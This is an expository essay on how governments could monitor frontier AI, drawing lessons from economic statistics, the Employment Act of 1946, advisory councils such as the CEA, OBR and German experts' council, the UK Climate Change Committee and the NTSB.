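# Public Monitoring of Frontier AI: Legal Duties, Expert Councils and the Search for Stable Indicators

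## What does it mean to monitor frontier AI?

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models can write text and computer code, interpret images, answer expert questions and carry out some long tasks with little supervision. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build most of the best-known ones. Monitoring frontier AI means repeatedly measuring the same things about these models and their effects, to detect changes and report them to people who can act on them. Governments already do this for prices, employment and infectious disease, but they monitor AI only partially, and legislators are now debating how much monitoring the law should require.

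Because "most capable" is a rank, a model can drop out of the frontier without changing if a competitor releases a better one. Lawmakers need a firmer definition and usually pick a stand-in: the computing power used to train the model (compute), the developer's revenue, or what the model can do in tests. None of these fits perfectly. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, told the White House science office in its *Response to the OSTP Request for Information National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* that the scope of frontier regulation is hard to define. The difficulty grows when a government does not publish its definition. Conner (2026) noted in October, in *The Many Open Questions*, that the Trump administration had not published its framework for advanced models, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

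### One release, five activities

People use "monitoring" for several different kinds of work. To see how they differ, suppose a company releases a model in March that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software.

If a tester gives an AI model 100 programs with planted flaws and the model finds 40 of them, the tester has made a measurement. Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, define measurement as gathering information that reduces expected uncertainty about something, so estimating the model's training compute would also count. An evaluation is a set of such trials, run to judge what one model can do and how dangerous it might be, and the conclusions apply only to that model.

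Monitoring starts when somebody tests earlier and later models on the same 100 programs, under the same conditions, and keeps adding to the record. A score of 40 means little until it is compared with earlier results, such as a score of 10 for the best model a year before. Whittlestone and Clark call monitoring "the process of operationalizing measurement over time". The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023), a British study of how a government could monitor AI, adds that the measurements must be in a common format.

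A forecaster uses the series to estimate when some model will find 90 of the flaws. A regulator can require the company to fix the model, restrict it or keep it off the market. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) recounts an example from June 2026, when the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations.

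Despite its name, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is mainly a regulatory bill. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), it would create a licensing regime requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Two rival bills, the SAFE AI Act and the FRONTIER Act, would also let the government block dangerous models. Such a regulator would need monitoring, and would probably generate a lot of it, but a body can monitor AI without the power to stop a release.

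### What developers know, and when everyone else finds out

A developer knows how much compute went into a model, what data it was trained on, how it performed in internal tests and how the company's own staff already use it. Outsiders mostly see the product. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its technical report left out the model's size, hardware, training compute, training method and dataset construction, citing competition and safety. The Ada Lovelace Institute accepts that a company may have good reasons to withhold such details, but objects that the company then decides what to disclose, regardless of what a government might need to know.

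Part of the gap concerns what happens inside the companies, which even paying customers cannot see. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports on a framework from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation that would make developers reveal how they use AI to build their next models. Testing the finished product would not show this. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, points out that no US federal law obliges developers to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, though some states have passed such laws. The US and Chinese governments agreed in September 2026 on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, but each must first learn of the incidents.

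Information can also arrive too late to be useful. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this the "evidence dilemma" in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations. AI capabilities advance quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly. A government that acts early may lock in measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

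Biological weapons give the clearest example. In 2025 several companies tested new models before release and could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing such weapons. Conclusive proof would have required something like an actual attempt, which might have ended in disaster, so the companies released the models with extra safeguards without waiting for it.

Annual summaries of the evidence on AI can fall out of date before the next edition appears. According to Bengio and colleagues, AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks of about half an hour in early 2026, against less than ten minutes a year before. A minister relying on the previous annual edition would have underestimated the length of these tasks by a factor of about three. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain why they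 began publishing shorter updates between editions. The first appeared in October 2025, according to AAP's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025).

Legislation also adds a delay. Most provisions of the SAFE AI Act, which Hashim and colleagues rate the strongest of the three bills, would take effect only after 18 months.

Monitoring can shorten only the delay between a change and someone noticing it. Evidence of harm still accumulates only as fast as the harm occurs, and early evidence is anecdotal. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) treats press coverage of AI incidents as an early-warning signal but a poor measure of how much harm there is. It advises public institutions neither to dismiss harms because the data are incomplete nor to claim more certainty than the data allow. This advice seems right, though it is hard to staff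 the work it requires.

### The 2021 proposal

Jess Whittlestone, then at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Jack Clark of Anthropic gave the first full statement of the idea in August 2021. They complained that governments use inflation figures to manage the economy and traffic counts to plan roads, but learn about AI by occasionally convening experts.

Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to monitor how well AI systems already in use perform, which groups they work poorly for, how widely they have spread and what harm they have done. Their example was facial recognition. In 2018 the Gender Shades project tested commercial vision systems and found that they performed unevenly across genders and skin types. IBM then updated its product. The next year the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and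 found large demographic disparities. Both audits measured performance at a single point in time, but developers keep updating their systems, so a product that passed last year may fail today. Whittlestone and Clark therefore asked for a continuous stream of results.

They also wanted governments to follow capabilities that had not yet reached the market. Governments would track which research fields attract attention and how fast models improve on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that researchers use to score models. They would also track inputs such as compute, data, talent and money, which may give earlier warning than benchmark scores. Comparing these measures could show, for example, that AI for attacking computer systems was advancing much faster than AI for defending them, and a government could then fund defence before the attacks came.

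Whittlestone and Clark argued that a government should own this work, even though universities and companies already do some of it. Officials who set the objectives would get answers to their own questions. The work would also train public servants to understand the technology, and a government could reuse its datasets and tools for the next problem without depending on a supplier. Whittlestone and Clark also worried that indexes at think tanks and companies might not last. Outside researchers could still do much of the work under grants or contracts, such as combing through papers for breakthroughs or designing new tests, but the objectives and the core infrastructure (the combined datasets, search tools and indexes) should stay with government.

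Whittlestone and Clark said that governments would look at what was commercially available and would not seek more information from companies than an ordinary customer gets, though they allowed for confidential sharing about security threats. This limit probably matters more now than it did then. It suits facial recognition software, which an agency can buy and test, but not a model that its developer uses internally before any customer sees it. Whittlestone went further in 2023 in GovAI's *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, where she and Nikhil Mulani suggested that leading developers voluntarily report compute requirements and the results of capability tests to a British government office before and during deployment.

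The 2021 paper closed with predictions of what would happen if governments did nothing. Britain and the United States now have testing bodies, AISI and CAISI, so events since 2021 are at best a loose test of those predictions.

- *Companies would deploy harmful technology while governments lacked the tools to respond.* This is hard to score. Bengio and colleagues find ample documentation of AI-assisted fraud, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery, and little systematic data on how common or severe these harms are. The missing measurements are the very thing needed to say how far the prediction came true.
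- *The information gap would widen, deployments would surprise policymakers, and hurried, ill-informed lawmaking would follow.* This has held up best. GPT-4's technical report shows the gap, and the Commerce Department's order of June 2026 looks a lot like the hurry, although it came from the executive and Congress has yet to pass a frontier AI law.
- *Private interests would fill the gap with measurement schemes that served commerce.* About half right. Twelve companies published or updated their own frameworks for managing frontier risks in 2025, most of them under no legal compulsion. But the monitors that the Ada Lovelace Institute surveyed in 2023 were a mixed group, with an annual report by venture capitalists alongside a Stanford index, a European Commission project and several nonprofits.

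### What only a government can collect

That survey led the Ada Lovelace Institute to ask what the existing monitors could not do even if they worked well. Epoch, a nonprofit that keeps a database of large models, relied on what developers chose to publish and on its own estimates for the rest. It would therefore miss unreleased models and see less as developers grew more secretive. Other projects relied on volunteers or on news reports, which cover spectacular failures more than small, widespread ones, and some projects had stopped.

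A government could legally require every developer above some threshold to report training compute and the size and origin of training data in a standard form. It could make cloud companies collect the same documents from customers who rent computing power to train models. It can also keep information confidential, which matters because some facts about powerful models would help criminals if published. A company may share those facts with a trusted public body but not with a newspaper or a rival. The Institute further argues that an elected government has a more legitimate claim than a company to decide which information is too dangerous to release.

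According to the same study, monitoring is limited because British powers mostly stop at the border and much frontier development happens elsewhere. Central government would often understand less than a specialist regulator does, so the medicines regulator, for example, should gather the facts about diagnostic software. But a single large model may underlie hundreds of products in different sectors, and it would not help for a dozen regulators to send its developer overlapping questionnaires. The study therefore proposes a central function that deals with developers directly. As first steps, the Institute suggested a national register of AI harms, regular figures on compute, and a request that developers give notice of large training runs. It warned that compute might become a worse guide to capability as training grew more efficient.

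### Who does what with the numbers

Collecting figures is only part of monitoring frontier AI. Whittlestone and Clark thought their plan was most likely to fail by producing a "measurement body" with no connection to the officials who make decisions. Distinguishing four roles makes it easier to see where such a connection breaks.

The *producer of data* makes the measurements. It can be a developer that logs its own tests, a government testing institute or a nonprofit like Epoch. The *interpreter* works out what the measurements mean together. Bengio's team does this for AI, and the Council of Economic Advisers, created by the Employment Act of 1946, does it for the American economy. The *audience* is the ministers, legislators and members of the public who read the interpretation. The *body that must respond* has a legal duty to answer, usually by a fixed date and with reasons.

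One organisation can fill more than one role, but sometimes it should not. If a developer runs the tests, interprets the results and publishes the summary, outsiders have nothing to check. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force, has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, which would let at least one other party see the data.

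The last role is most often vacant. Bengio's team makes no policy recommendations, so governments have nothing they must accept or refuse. In the US Congress, it is unclear even who the audience would be. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), some incoming committee leaders oppose a possible House panel on AI because it would cut into their jurisdictions, and a Senate leader has not said whether he wants a joint committee.

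Governments facing a new subject often appoint an ad hoc commission, a group of experts that answers one question by a deadline and then dissolves. Whittlestone and Clark concede that this can be the best method where very little is known or much has changed at once. They object that somebody must first notice the need for a commission, and that for many developments in AI this would require a continuous record.

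A standing mandate, a legal duty that continues after the first report, provides that record. It requires a named body to repeat its assessment every year using comparable methods, whether or not the subject is in the news. A minister who doesn't want a report on AI can decline to appoint a commission, but would have to repeal or defy a law to stop a standing body from reporting. The drawback is that a body with a fixed duty may keep publishing a figure long after it has lost most of its meaning.

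The *International AI Safety Report* falls between the two. It has appeared more than once, under a mandate from the leaders who met at Bletchley Park in 2023, and its editors can change the timetable when the field speeds up. But the mandate doesn't empower them to make developers disclose any figures.

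## How did watching the economy become a legal duty?

The United States entered the Great Depression without a figure for the size of its economy. Presidents Hoover and Roosevelt based policy on share prices, counts of loaded railway freight cars and incomplete indices of industrial production. Senator Robert La Follette thought more federal spending would help end the slump and wanted to know where the money should go. In 1932 his Senate Resolution 220 ordered a report on national income for 1929 to 1931. *The Evolution of U.S. National Income Accounting* (Bureau of Economic Analysis, 2020) traces the demand for such figures partly to the First World War, when planners had struggled for lack of data.

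### Kuznets's first estimate

The Commerce Department put Simon Kuznets in charge of the work. He came from the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private institute that had already published similar estimates. The department's report, *National Income, 1929-32* (1934), reached the Senate in January 1934.

Kuznets calculated two totals. Income produced was the market value of all goods and services, minus the materials and equipment used up in making them. Income paid out was what people received in wages, salaries, interest, dividends and similar payments. The two differ by whatever businesses save or lose. A company with a net product of $1 million that pays out $900,000 and keeps $100,000 adds $1 million to income produced but only $900,000 to income paid out.

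Between 1929 and 1932, income paid out fell by 40 per cent, from $81.1 billion to $48.9 billion, and income produced fell by 53 per cent, from $83.0 billion to $39.4 billion. The longest earlier series went back to 1909 and included only one major depression, in which income fell by 14.4 per cent.

Kuznets spent much of his first chapter explaining the limits of these totals. He left out housework because he had no reliable way to value it. He also left out most earnings from odd jobs, and he thought this somewhat exaggerated the decline because more people were living on such work. He also did not correct for falling prices. The only usable cost-of-living index covered urban wage earners and used weights from a survey 15 years old. Applying that index anyway reduces the 40 per cent fall to about 25 per cent.

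Kuznets warned that a nation's welfare could "scarcely be inferred from a measurement of national income", and that small changes in the totals might not be real. He admitted that the estimates for several industries were at best well-considered guesses. He therefore published the components separately, so that readers with a different definition of income could add them up differently. By June, *National Income, 1929-1932* (Kuznets, 1934) had revised the January figures.

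The first official estimate came out a year after the period it described, omitted a large share of the country's work and needed correcting within five months. It was still a far better measure of the economy than freight-car counts. Eleven years later, senators could draft a bill requiring the President to make calculations using the gross national product.

### The bill of 1945

Senator James Murray of Montana introduced the Full Employment Bill on 22 January 1945, for himself and three colleagues. The bill, printed in full in the Congressional Record (1945), gave Americans who were able to work and looking for work a right to a regular full-time job. If private business and the states did not generate enough jobs, the federal government would have to supply enough investment and spending to make up the difference.

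Each year the President would send Congress a "National Production and Employment Budget" that estimated the labour force and the total spending needed to employ it, and forecast actual spending. Suppose that full employment required $200 billion of spending and forecasters expected $185 billion. The President would first propose ways to get businesses, consumers and the states to spend more. If those measures would probably add $9 billion of the missing $15 billion, he would then have to propose a federal programme to supply the other $6 billion. If forecast spending was higher than full employment required, he would propose measures against inflation.

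In the example, an error of only 3 per cent in the $200 billion estimate would be $6 billion, as large as the whole federal programme. Kuznets had warned against reading much into small differences between national income figures, but Murray's bill would have based a spending proposal on a small difference between two forecasts.

The bill also promised less than it seemed to. A closing section ruled out any spending that Congress had not separately authorised, and Murray wrote in his explanatory notes that the bill did not guarantee any individual a job.

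Opponents of the bill in the House set out to remove "dangerous federal commitments and assurances" while keeping some machinery for economic planning, according to Federal Reserve History's *Employment Act of 1946*. A House print of the bill from December, published by the U.S. Congress (1945), shows the title and the employment clauses struck through. By then, the bill's promise had already softened from a right to a job to an entitlement to an "opportunity" for one. Truman (1945) wrote to congressional leaders on 20 December asking for a bill close to the Senate's version, but he did not get one.

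### What the Act of 1946 required

In the *Employment Act of 1946* (1946), the U.S. Congress kept the reporting and dropped the guarantee.

| | Bill as introduced, January 1945 | Act, February 1946 |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | A right to full-time employment | "Maximum employment, production, and purchasing power" |
| Federal duty | Provide the spending that full employment needs | Use "all practicable means" consistent with other national policy |
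| President's document | A budget with a calculated gap and a programme to close it | An Economic Report on levels, trends and policy |
| Expert body | None, apart from optional advisory boards | A council of three |
| Committee of Congress | 30 members, with power to subpoena | 14 members, with no subpoena power in the text |

Section 2 declares a "continuing policy and responsibility" of the federal government, and the word "continuing" makes this a standing mandate. The government must promote maximum employment by practicable means, consistent with its other needs and obligations, while fostering free enterprise. These qualifications are so broad that it is hard to imagine a government breaching the mandate, and an unemployed person could not sue to enforce it.

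Section 3 is more exact and requires the President to send Congress an Economic Report every year. The report must set out the current levels of employment, production and purchasing power, the levels needed to carry out the policy, and foreseeable trends. It must also review the government's programme over the past year and present a plan.

Section 4 creates the Council of Economic Advisers. The President appoints three members with the Senate's consent, and each must be "exceptionally qualified" to interpret economic developments. They help prepare the Economic Report, gather information on trends, judge whether federal programmes are working and recommend policy. Congress let the council hire specialists outside the civil-service rules and capped its payroll at $345,000 a year, which left $300,000 for staff after the three members received $15,000 each.

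It gave the council no power to demand information from anyone. To avoid duplication, the members were to use statistics from other agencies and private research institutes as far as possible. That worked because the Commerce and Labor Departments were already producing such statistics.

Section 5 created the joint committee, now called the Joint Economic Committee, with seven senators and seven representatives. It must study the economy continuously and report to both houses on each of the President's main recommendations. The report was originally due by 1 May. Congress moved the deadline to 1 February, which left the committee a few weeks at most, and then to 1 March, according to an annotated text of the Act.

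This duty requires the legislature to respond to the President. The council sends the President an annual report, but the Act does not require him to answer it or to explain why he has ignored it.

The effect of the Employment Act of 1946 is hard to judge. In *Keynesianism, Pennsylvania Avenue Style*, the economist J. Bradford DeLong treats it as a convenient marker for a wider change of opinion, in which the federal government took on the job of stabilising the economy. On that reading, postwar governments would probably have fought recessions even without it.

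### Nourse, Keyserling and the council's near-death

Congress did not specify in the Act whether the advisers should speak in public. The council's first chairman, Edwin Nourse, thought they should give the President expert advice in private. Its vice chairman, Leon Keyserling, was ready to argue for the President's programme in front of Congress and the press.

There were good arguments on both sides about whether council members should testify before Congress. A President is more likely to hear bad news from an adviser who will not repeat it to a committee, and someone who has defended a policy in public will find it awkward to report later that it is failing. But Congress had told the council to develop and recommend policy as well as monitor the economy, and the joint committee needed someone to question about the President's report. Truman had also promised, in his *Statement by the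 President Upon Nominating Edwin G. Nourse as a Member*, that the council would present its analysis "to the nation".

The quarrel was public by November 1947. The Truman Library's *Nourse, Edwin G. Papers* list a memo from that month on testifying to Congress and an article headed "Economic Advisors Disagree on Staying Shy of Congress". Time's *Too Old for Such Nonsense* reports that by 1949, whenever Nourse spoke in public, Keyserling, in the next room, wrote a long letter challenging him and kept a carbon copy. Nourse wrote back, also for the record. The third member, John D. Clark, wavered between them.

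Nourse left in 1949, after publicly doubting Keyserling's forecast of a $350 billion national income by 1958, which Truman had adopted as a political slogan. Keyserling, who replaced him, had never kept the council's work separate from the administration's politics. In Hess (1971), *Oral History Interview with Leon H. Keyserling*, he lists both his seat on the council and his membership of a group that met at the Wardman Park hotel among his roles in Truman's domestic programme. Time's *New Pulse-Feeler* recalled that Nourse had wanted to hold a thermometer under the nation's tongue, and complained that the council under Keyserling seemed to take Truman's pulse instead.

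Congress was losing patience as well. Porter (2017) records that Congress cut the council's appropriation twice, and that the Hoover Commission on government organisation recommended replacing the council with a single economic adviser. Congress funded the council for only part of the fiscal year in which Eisenhower took office, and the money ran out in early 1953. The council still existed in law but could not pay a staff. This matters for the design of any permanent council, because a legislature can end one by withholding money, without repealing the law that created it.

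Eisenhower could have let the council lapse, but on the advice of his aide Gabriel Hauge he brought in Arthur Burns, an academic economist, and in June sent Congress a plan to rebuild it around its chairman. The plan gave the chairman alone the power to hire staff and to report to the President on the council's work (White House, 1953). It also abolished the post of vice chairman, so a rival member could no longer run a competing operation.

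The plan settled who was in charge, but testimony remained a matter of custom. Time reported that under Nixon, the council's chairman, Herbert Stein, readily agreed to appear before the joint committee, while another economic adviser, Kenneth Rush, refused, citing executive privilege.

Nourse was probably right that the council would lose its standing as a neutral observer if it took up advocacy. But the damage was limited to the council. Keyserling's critics could dismiss his forecasts and still trust the unemployment rate, because he did not produce it.

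### Goals with numbers

Thirty years later Congress tried to restore some of what it had cut. The Full Employment and Balanced Growth Act of 1978, usually called Humphrey-Hawkins after its sponsors, added numerical goals to the *Employment Act of 1946*. By 1983, unemployment was to fall to 4 per cent among people aged 16 and over and 3 per cent among those aged 20 and over, inflation to 3 per cent, and federal spending to 20 per cent of gross national product. Inflation was to fall to zero by 1988. Under the Act, efforts to reduce inflation were not to interfere with the unemployment goal.

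Congress defined inflation by the Consumer Price Index and unemployment by the rate the Bureau of Labor Statistics published. That rate had to be calculated by the procedures in force on 27 October 1978, so a later government could not reach the target by changing the method.

From the second Economic Report onwards, the President could recommend a new timetable, and Jimmy Carter did so at the first opportunity. In January 1980 he postponed the 4 per cent unemployment goal to 1985 and the 3 per cent inflation goal to 1988.

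In 1983, unemployment averaged 9.6 per cent and federal spending was about 23 per cent of national output. Inflation was close to its target, at a little over 3 per cent, but a deep recession had brought it down, and the 1978 Act had directed governments not to lower inflation by raising unemployment. In 1988 prices rose by about 4 per cent. Unemployment has since averaged 4 per cent or less in several years, beginning with 2000, but by then hardly anyone was using the Act to guide policy.

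The goals failed as instruments for running the economy, but anyone with the published series could see that the government had missed them and by how much. That would have been impossible with a goal of "maximum employment". The reporting duties lasted longer. The 1978 Humphrey-Hawkins Act added the requirement that the Federal Reserve report to Congress on monetary policy twice a year, and the Fed's chair still testifies on that schedule. The wording of the Fed's "dual mandate" of maximum employment and stable prices comes from a 1977 law, although MinnPost's *75 years after its passage the Employment Act still shapes federal economic policy* (2021) credits the mandate to the 1978 Act.

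### Advisers at a greater distance

West Germany chose a different design in 1963. Its Council of Economic Experts has five members, usually professors, whom the Federal President appoints on the government's proposal for five-year terms. They may not sit in the government or parliament, or represent a business association or trade union. Every autumn they publish a report on the whole economy, and the government must give parliament its written position within eight weeks. A member who disagrees with the majority can publish a dissent in the report, which would have let Nourse and Keyserling set out their disagreements in public.

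The law also forbids the German council from recommending specific measures. The council may point out undesirable developments and possible ways to avoid them. In practice this distinction is hard to maintain, and the council's reports are often blunt about policy.

The government must respond to the council but need not agree with it. In November 2014 the council partly blamed the coming national minimum wage for weaker growth. Chancellor Angela Merkel replied that it was not trivial to understand how a law not yet in force could already be slowing the economy. The minimum wage took effect in January 2015. Still, the disagreement was public and each side set out its position in a document, which is roughly as much as the 1963 law can achieve.

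Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), set up in 2010 and given a legal basis in 2011, has a narrower job and stronger powers. It produces the official forecasts for the economy and the public finances at least twice a year, and it judges whether the government is on course to meet its own fiscal rules. It has a legal right to the government information it needs, but it may not examine alternative policies. The Treasury Committee of the House of Commons can veto the appointment or dismissal of the OBR's leaders. A Chancellor who rejects the OBR's forecast must explain why to Parliament.

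In September 2022 Kwasi Kwarteng, then Chancellor, announced about £45 billion of tax cuts without asking the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) for a forecast. The price of government bonds fell so sharply that the Bank of England had to step in, and Kwarteng lost his job within weeks. Investors disliked the size of the borrowing as well as the missing forecast. In response, Parliament passed a law in 2024 that lets the OBR publish an assessment on its own initiative if a government announces very large measures without one.

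The American council has direct access to the President, so outsiders discount what it says in public. The German council is freer to criticise but has less influence on decisions while ministers are still making them. The OBR has both access and independence, probably because it answers so few questions. None of the three could easily combine access, independence and a broad remit, and a body for AI would face the same choice.

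### Who protects the figures?

All of these councils interpret numbers that somebody else collects. If people stop believing the numbers, the quality of the council hardly matters.

By law, the US Commissioner of Labor Statistics serves a four-year term "unless sooner removed". On 1 August 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that employers had added 73,000 jobs in July, and it lowered its earlier figures for May and June by a combined 258,000. President Trump dismissed the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day. He claimed, without giving evidence, that the figures had been rigged.

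Such revisions are a normal part of the method. The bureau publishes a first estimate from the employers who reply on time, then corrects it as late replies arrive. Once a year it checks the survey against tax records that cover nearly all employers. The commissioner does not compile the monthly number and sees it only when it is nearly ready for release. William Beach, whom Trump had appointed to the same post in his first term, called the dismissal groundless.

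The deputy commissioner took over, and the monthly releases continued. Trump nominated E. J. Antoni, an economist at the conservative Heritage Foundation who had suggested suspending the monthly jobs report, and withdrew the nomination at the end of September. While the nomination was pending, the bureau's annual check preliminarily found that the economy had 911,000 fewer jobs in March 2025 than the survey had shown. The White House took this as proof that the bureau was failing. The error was large, but the bureau found and published it through its usual procedure, which is some evidence that the bureau was working properly.

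A few weeks later an ordinary budget dispute did worse damage to the series. The government shut down for lack of an appropriation, interviewers could not survey households, and the bureau never published an unemployment rate for October 2025, the first gap since the monthly series began in 1948.

The legal protection is weak, but the practical safeguards are stronger. The methods are public, hundreds of staff work on the data, and outsiders can check the figures against tax records and data from private payroll companies. A President can quickly remove the official in charge, but it would be much harder to falsify the figures without outsiders noticing. The public might still lose trust in the figures even if no one falsifies them.

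### The automation inquiry of 1955

The joint committee has examined a technology before. In October 1955 its Subcommittee on Economic Stabilization, under Representative Wright Patman of Texas, held nine days of hearings on "automation and technological change". *Lessons From 1955* (Frazier, 2025) describes witnesses who marvelled at computers that could process insurance claims and predicted "thinking robots" that would forecast the weather and repair televisions.

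Patman needed no new law for this because the committee already had a staff, the power to hold hearings and a continuing duty to study the economy, and automation was clearly relevant to employment. The committee returned to the subject in further hearings in 1957 and 1960.

The subcommittee made 11 recommendations. It put a growing economy first, so that displaced workers would have other jobs. It wanted better education and local training, and it wanted the government to set an example in how it treated its own staff. It said that employers who automated should bear some of the human costs of displacement and retraining, and that unions should not mount a "blind defense of the status quo". It also asked for more economic analysis and labour-market research, with the findings widely shared.

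Frazier, a legal scholar, offers the report as a model for AI policy. He prefers it to laws aimed at catastrophic risks, which he considers speculative, so he is arguing for a policy as well as recounting history. He credits the strong growth of the 1950s and 1960s with helping workers move into new jobs, but that growth had many causes, and he does not show that the subcommittee's advice was one of them.

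The request for more research seems the most telling part, because the subcommittee had national income, employment and price statistics that La Follette lacked in 1932, yet they did not show what automation in particular was doing. National totals can hold steady while one group of workers loses badly. Frazier finds the same gap today in the United States, which has no comprehensive, standard measure of which jobs are most exposed to AI or which retraining programmes work.

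The committee's remit also limited the inquiry. An economic committee asks about jobs and output. It would have had little reason to ask whether a machine could help someone attack a power grid, and it could not have found out from the statistics it relied on.

### What could carry over to AI

A legislature can adopt the procedures of the economic model without an agreed statistic. It can require an annual report on frontier AI by a fixed date, appoint a few qualified people to write it, let them hire specialists quickly and require a committee to answer each main recommendation. It can also copy the German deadline for a government reply. The German rule on dissents might be more useful in AI than in economics, since AI experts disagree about the basic facts as well as policy. The events of 1953 are a reason to fund such a body for several years at a time.

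Congress could tell the economic council to rely on other agencies because those agencies had censuses, surveys and tax returns. An AI council under the same clause would have much less to rely on, because developers hold most of the important facts. It would need a right of access to information, as the OBR has, and it would have to cover private companies as well as ministries.

The numerical parts are the hardest to apply to AI. The 1978 goals could name a statistical series and fix its method because the unemployment rate means much the same thing from one decade to the next. The OBR's verdicts on fiscal rules also depend on an agreed definition of debt. But AI benchmarks can become too easy for the best models within a year or two, so a law that fixed one in place would soon measure nothing useful.

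For AI, the closer precedent is probably La Follette's resolution of 1932. The Senate ordered a first measurement when no agreed figure existed, and Kuznets supplied one, stating his definitions, showing the parts separately and marking his guesses as guesses. The duty to report every year came twelve years after his estimate. A legislature could order a similar first account of frontier AI before anyone agrees on an index, but it would have to settle access to records. Kuznets could get special tabulations of corporate tax returns from the Bureau of Internal Revenue, and nobody yet holds the equivalent records for AI developers.

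## What can be learned from climate, finance, accident and technology bodies?

Economic councils mostly interpret statistics that other agencies collect, and they struggle mainly to get anyone to act on their findings. Bodies that monitor the climate, banks, transport accidents and new technology share that problem and have others. Ministers delay reports, governments quarrel over wording, companies hold the data and legislatures stop funding the work. Six such bodies each have a legal device meant to address one of these problems, and each device has been used long enough to show where it fails.

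### Making a government answer

The *Climate Change Act 2008* (2008) gives Britain's Climate Change Committee a chair and five to eight other members. The Act sets a 2050 target for the country's greenhouse gas emissions and provides for five-year caps on emissions, called "carbon budgets", in the years before then. The committee advises on the level of each budget. Every year it must also report to Parliament on the progress so far, the further progress needed and whether the country is likely to meet its budgets and the 2050 target. The report is normally due on 30 June, and the minister must lay a response to its points before Parliament by 15 October.

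Ministers may give the committee guidance and binding directions on how it does its work, but the *Climate Change Act 2008* does not let them direct "the content of any advice or report". Ministers also appoint the committee's members and set its budget, so it is less independent than that clause suggests.

Governments have roughly kept to the timetable. In 2023 the committee reported on 28 June, and ministers moved the deadline for their response from 15 to 31 October, according to the *Explanatory Memorandum to the Response to the Committee on Climate Change Report* (Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, 2023). They took extra time again in 2025, publishing the *Government response to the Climate Change Committee* (UK Government, 2025) on 29 October. On the same day they published replies to each of the committee's 59 recommendations on adapting to a warmer climate (UK Government,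 2025).

Answering late causes ministers a little trouble, because they have to make a formal order that either House can vote down. UK Parliament's record of the *Response to the Committee on Climate Change Report (Extension of Period) Order* (2025) shows that the committee that checks such orders drew this one to the special attention of both Houses.

The answers arrive on time, but the policy often falls short of the advice. In *Progress in reducing emissions* (2026), the Climate Change Committee found that UK emissions had halved since 1990 and that the country had met its first three carbon budgets, but it opened the report by telling the government that it was not moving fast enough. The UK has promised to cut emissions by at least 68 per cent from their 1990 level by 2030, and the committee sorted the cuts this requires by the quality of the plans behind them. Credible plans covered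 44 per cent of these cuts, plans with some risks 15 per cent, plans with significant risks 19 per cent and insufficient plans 4 per cent. The government had no plans for the remaining 17 per cent.

The committee had made a similar assessment the year before, so it could also report that the two better groups of plans would now cut emissions by about 11 million tonnes more. In November 2026 MPs on the House of Commons Energy Security and Net Zero Committee complained that the government's failure to act on the committee's advice was harming Britain's credibility abroad.

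Campaigners have had more success with a different part of the Act. In 2022 and again in 2024, the High Court ruled that the government's plans for meeting the carbon budgets were unlawful. Both rulings were based on the government's duty to prepare adequate plans, not its duty to answer the committee. A judge can compare a plan with a numerical cap but can do little about a reply that is merely unconvincing. An AI adviser would start with a government duty to respond to its advice, but without caps that a judge could compare the government's plans against.

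The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) also gets answers, though it writes about particular accidents. Congress set it up inside the Department of Transportation in 1967 and made it fully independent in 1974. The department regulates much of the transport industry, so its own rules or inspectors may have contributed to a crash, and its employees would find that awkward to report. No more than three of the board's five members may belong to the same political party. The board can inspect wreckage and issue subpoenas, but it cannot write safety rules or fine anyone.

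The board makes recommendations instead. The Secretary of Transportation must reply in writing within 90 days to each one sent to the department. The reply must state whether the department will adopt the recommendation in full, in part or not at all, and give reasons for a refusal. Companies have no such duty, but the board publishes a running record of what they do with the recommendations they receive. Over the years, recipients have adopted roughly four in five recommendations.

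Two other rules help the board establish the facts. Airlines and manufacturers can join an investigation as "parties" and lend their engineers, who usually know the aircraft better than any official. The parties do not help write the findings. Nobody may use the board's reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, so the board can name a probable cause without deciding who is liable.

The remaining fifth of the recommendations can take decades. After two trains collided at Darien, Connecticut, in 1969, the board asked for an automatic system that would stop a train when the driver failed to, but it had no power to require one. Congress required such systems in 2008, after a collision at Chatsworth, California, killed 25 people. The railways finished installing them in December 2020, about half a century after the Darien collision.

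The board also investigates after the damage is done. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. In data that the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, already had, investigators found more than 15,000 close encounters between helicopters and airliners near the airport since October 2021. Nobody had used the data to warn anyone who could move the helicopter route.

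### Keeping the reports coming

A duty to respond to a report has no effect if the report never appears. Congress tried to prevent this in the Global Change Research Act of 1990 by requiring regular reports. *Scientific assessment* in the U.S. Code (2021) requires a council of federal agencies to send the President and Congress an assessment at least every four years. The assessment must discuss scientific uncertainties, analyse the effects of global change on matters such as farming, energy, health and water, and project the main trends for the next 25 to 100 years. The Congressional Research Service (2025) describes the programme behind the assessments as a platform for coordinating research across agencies.

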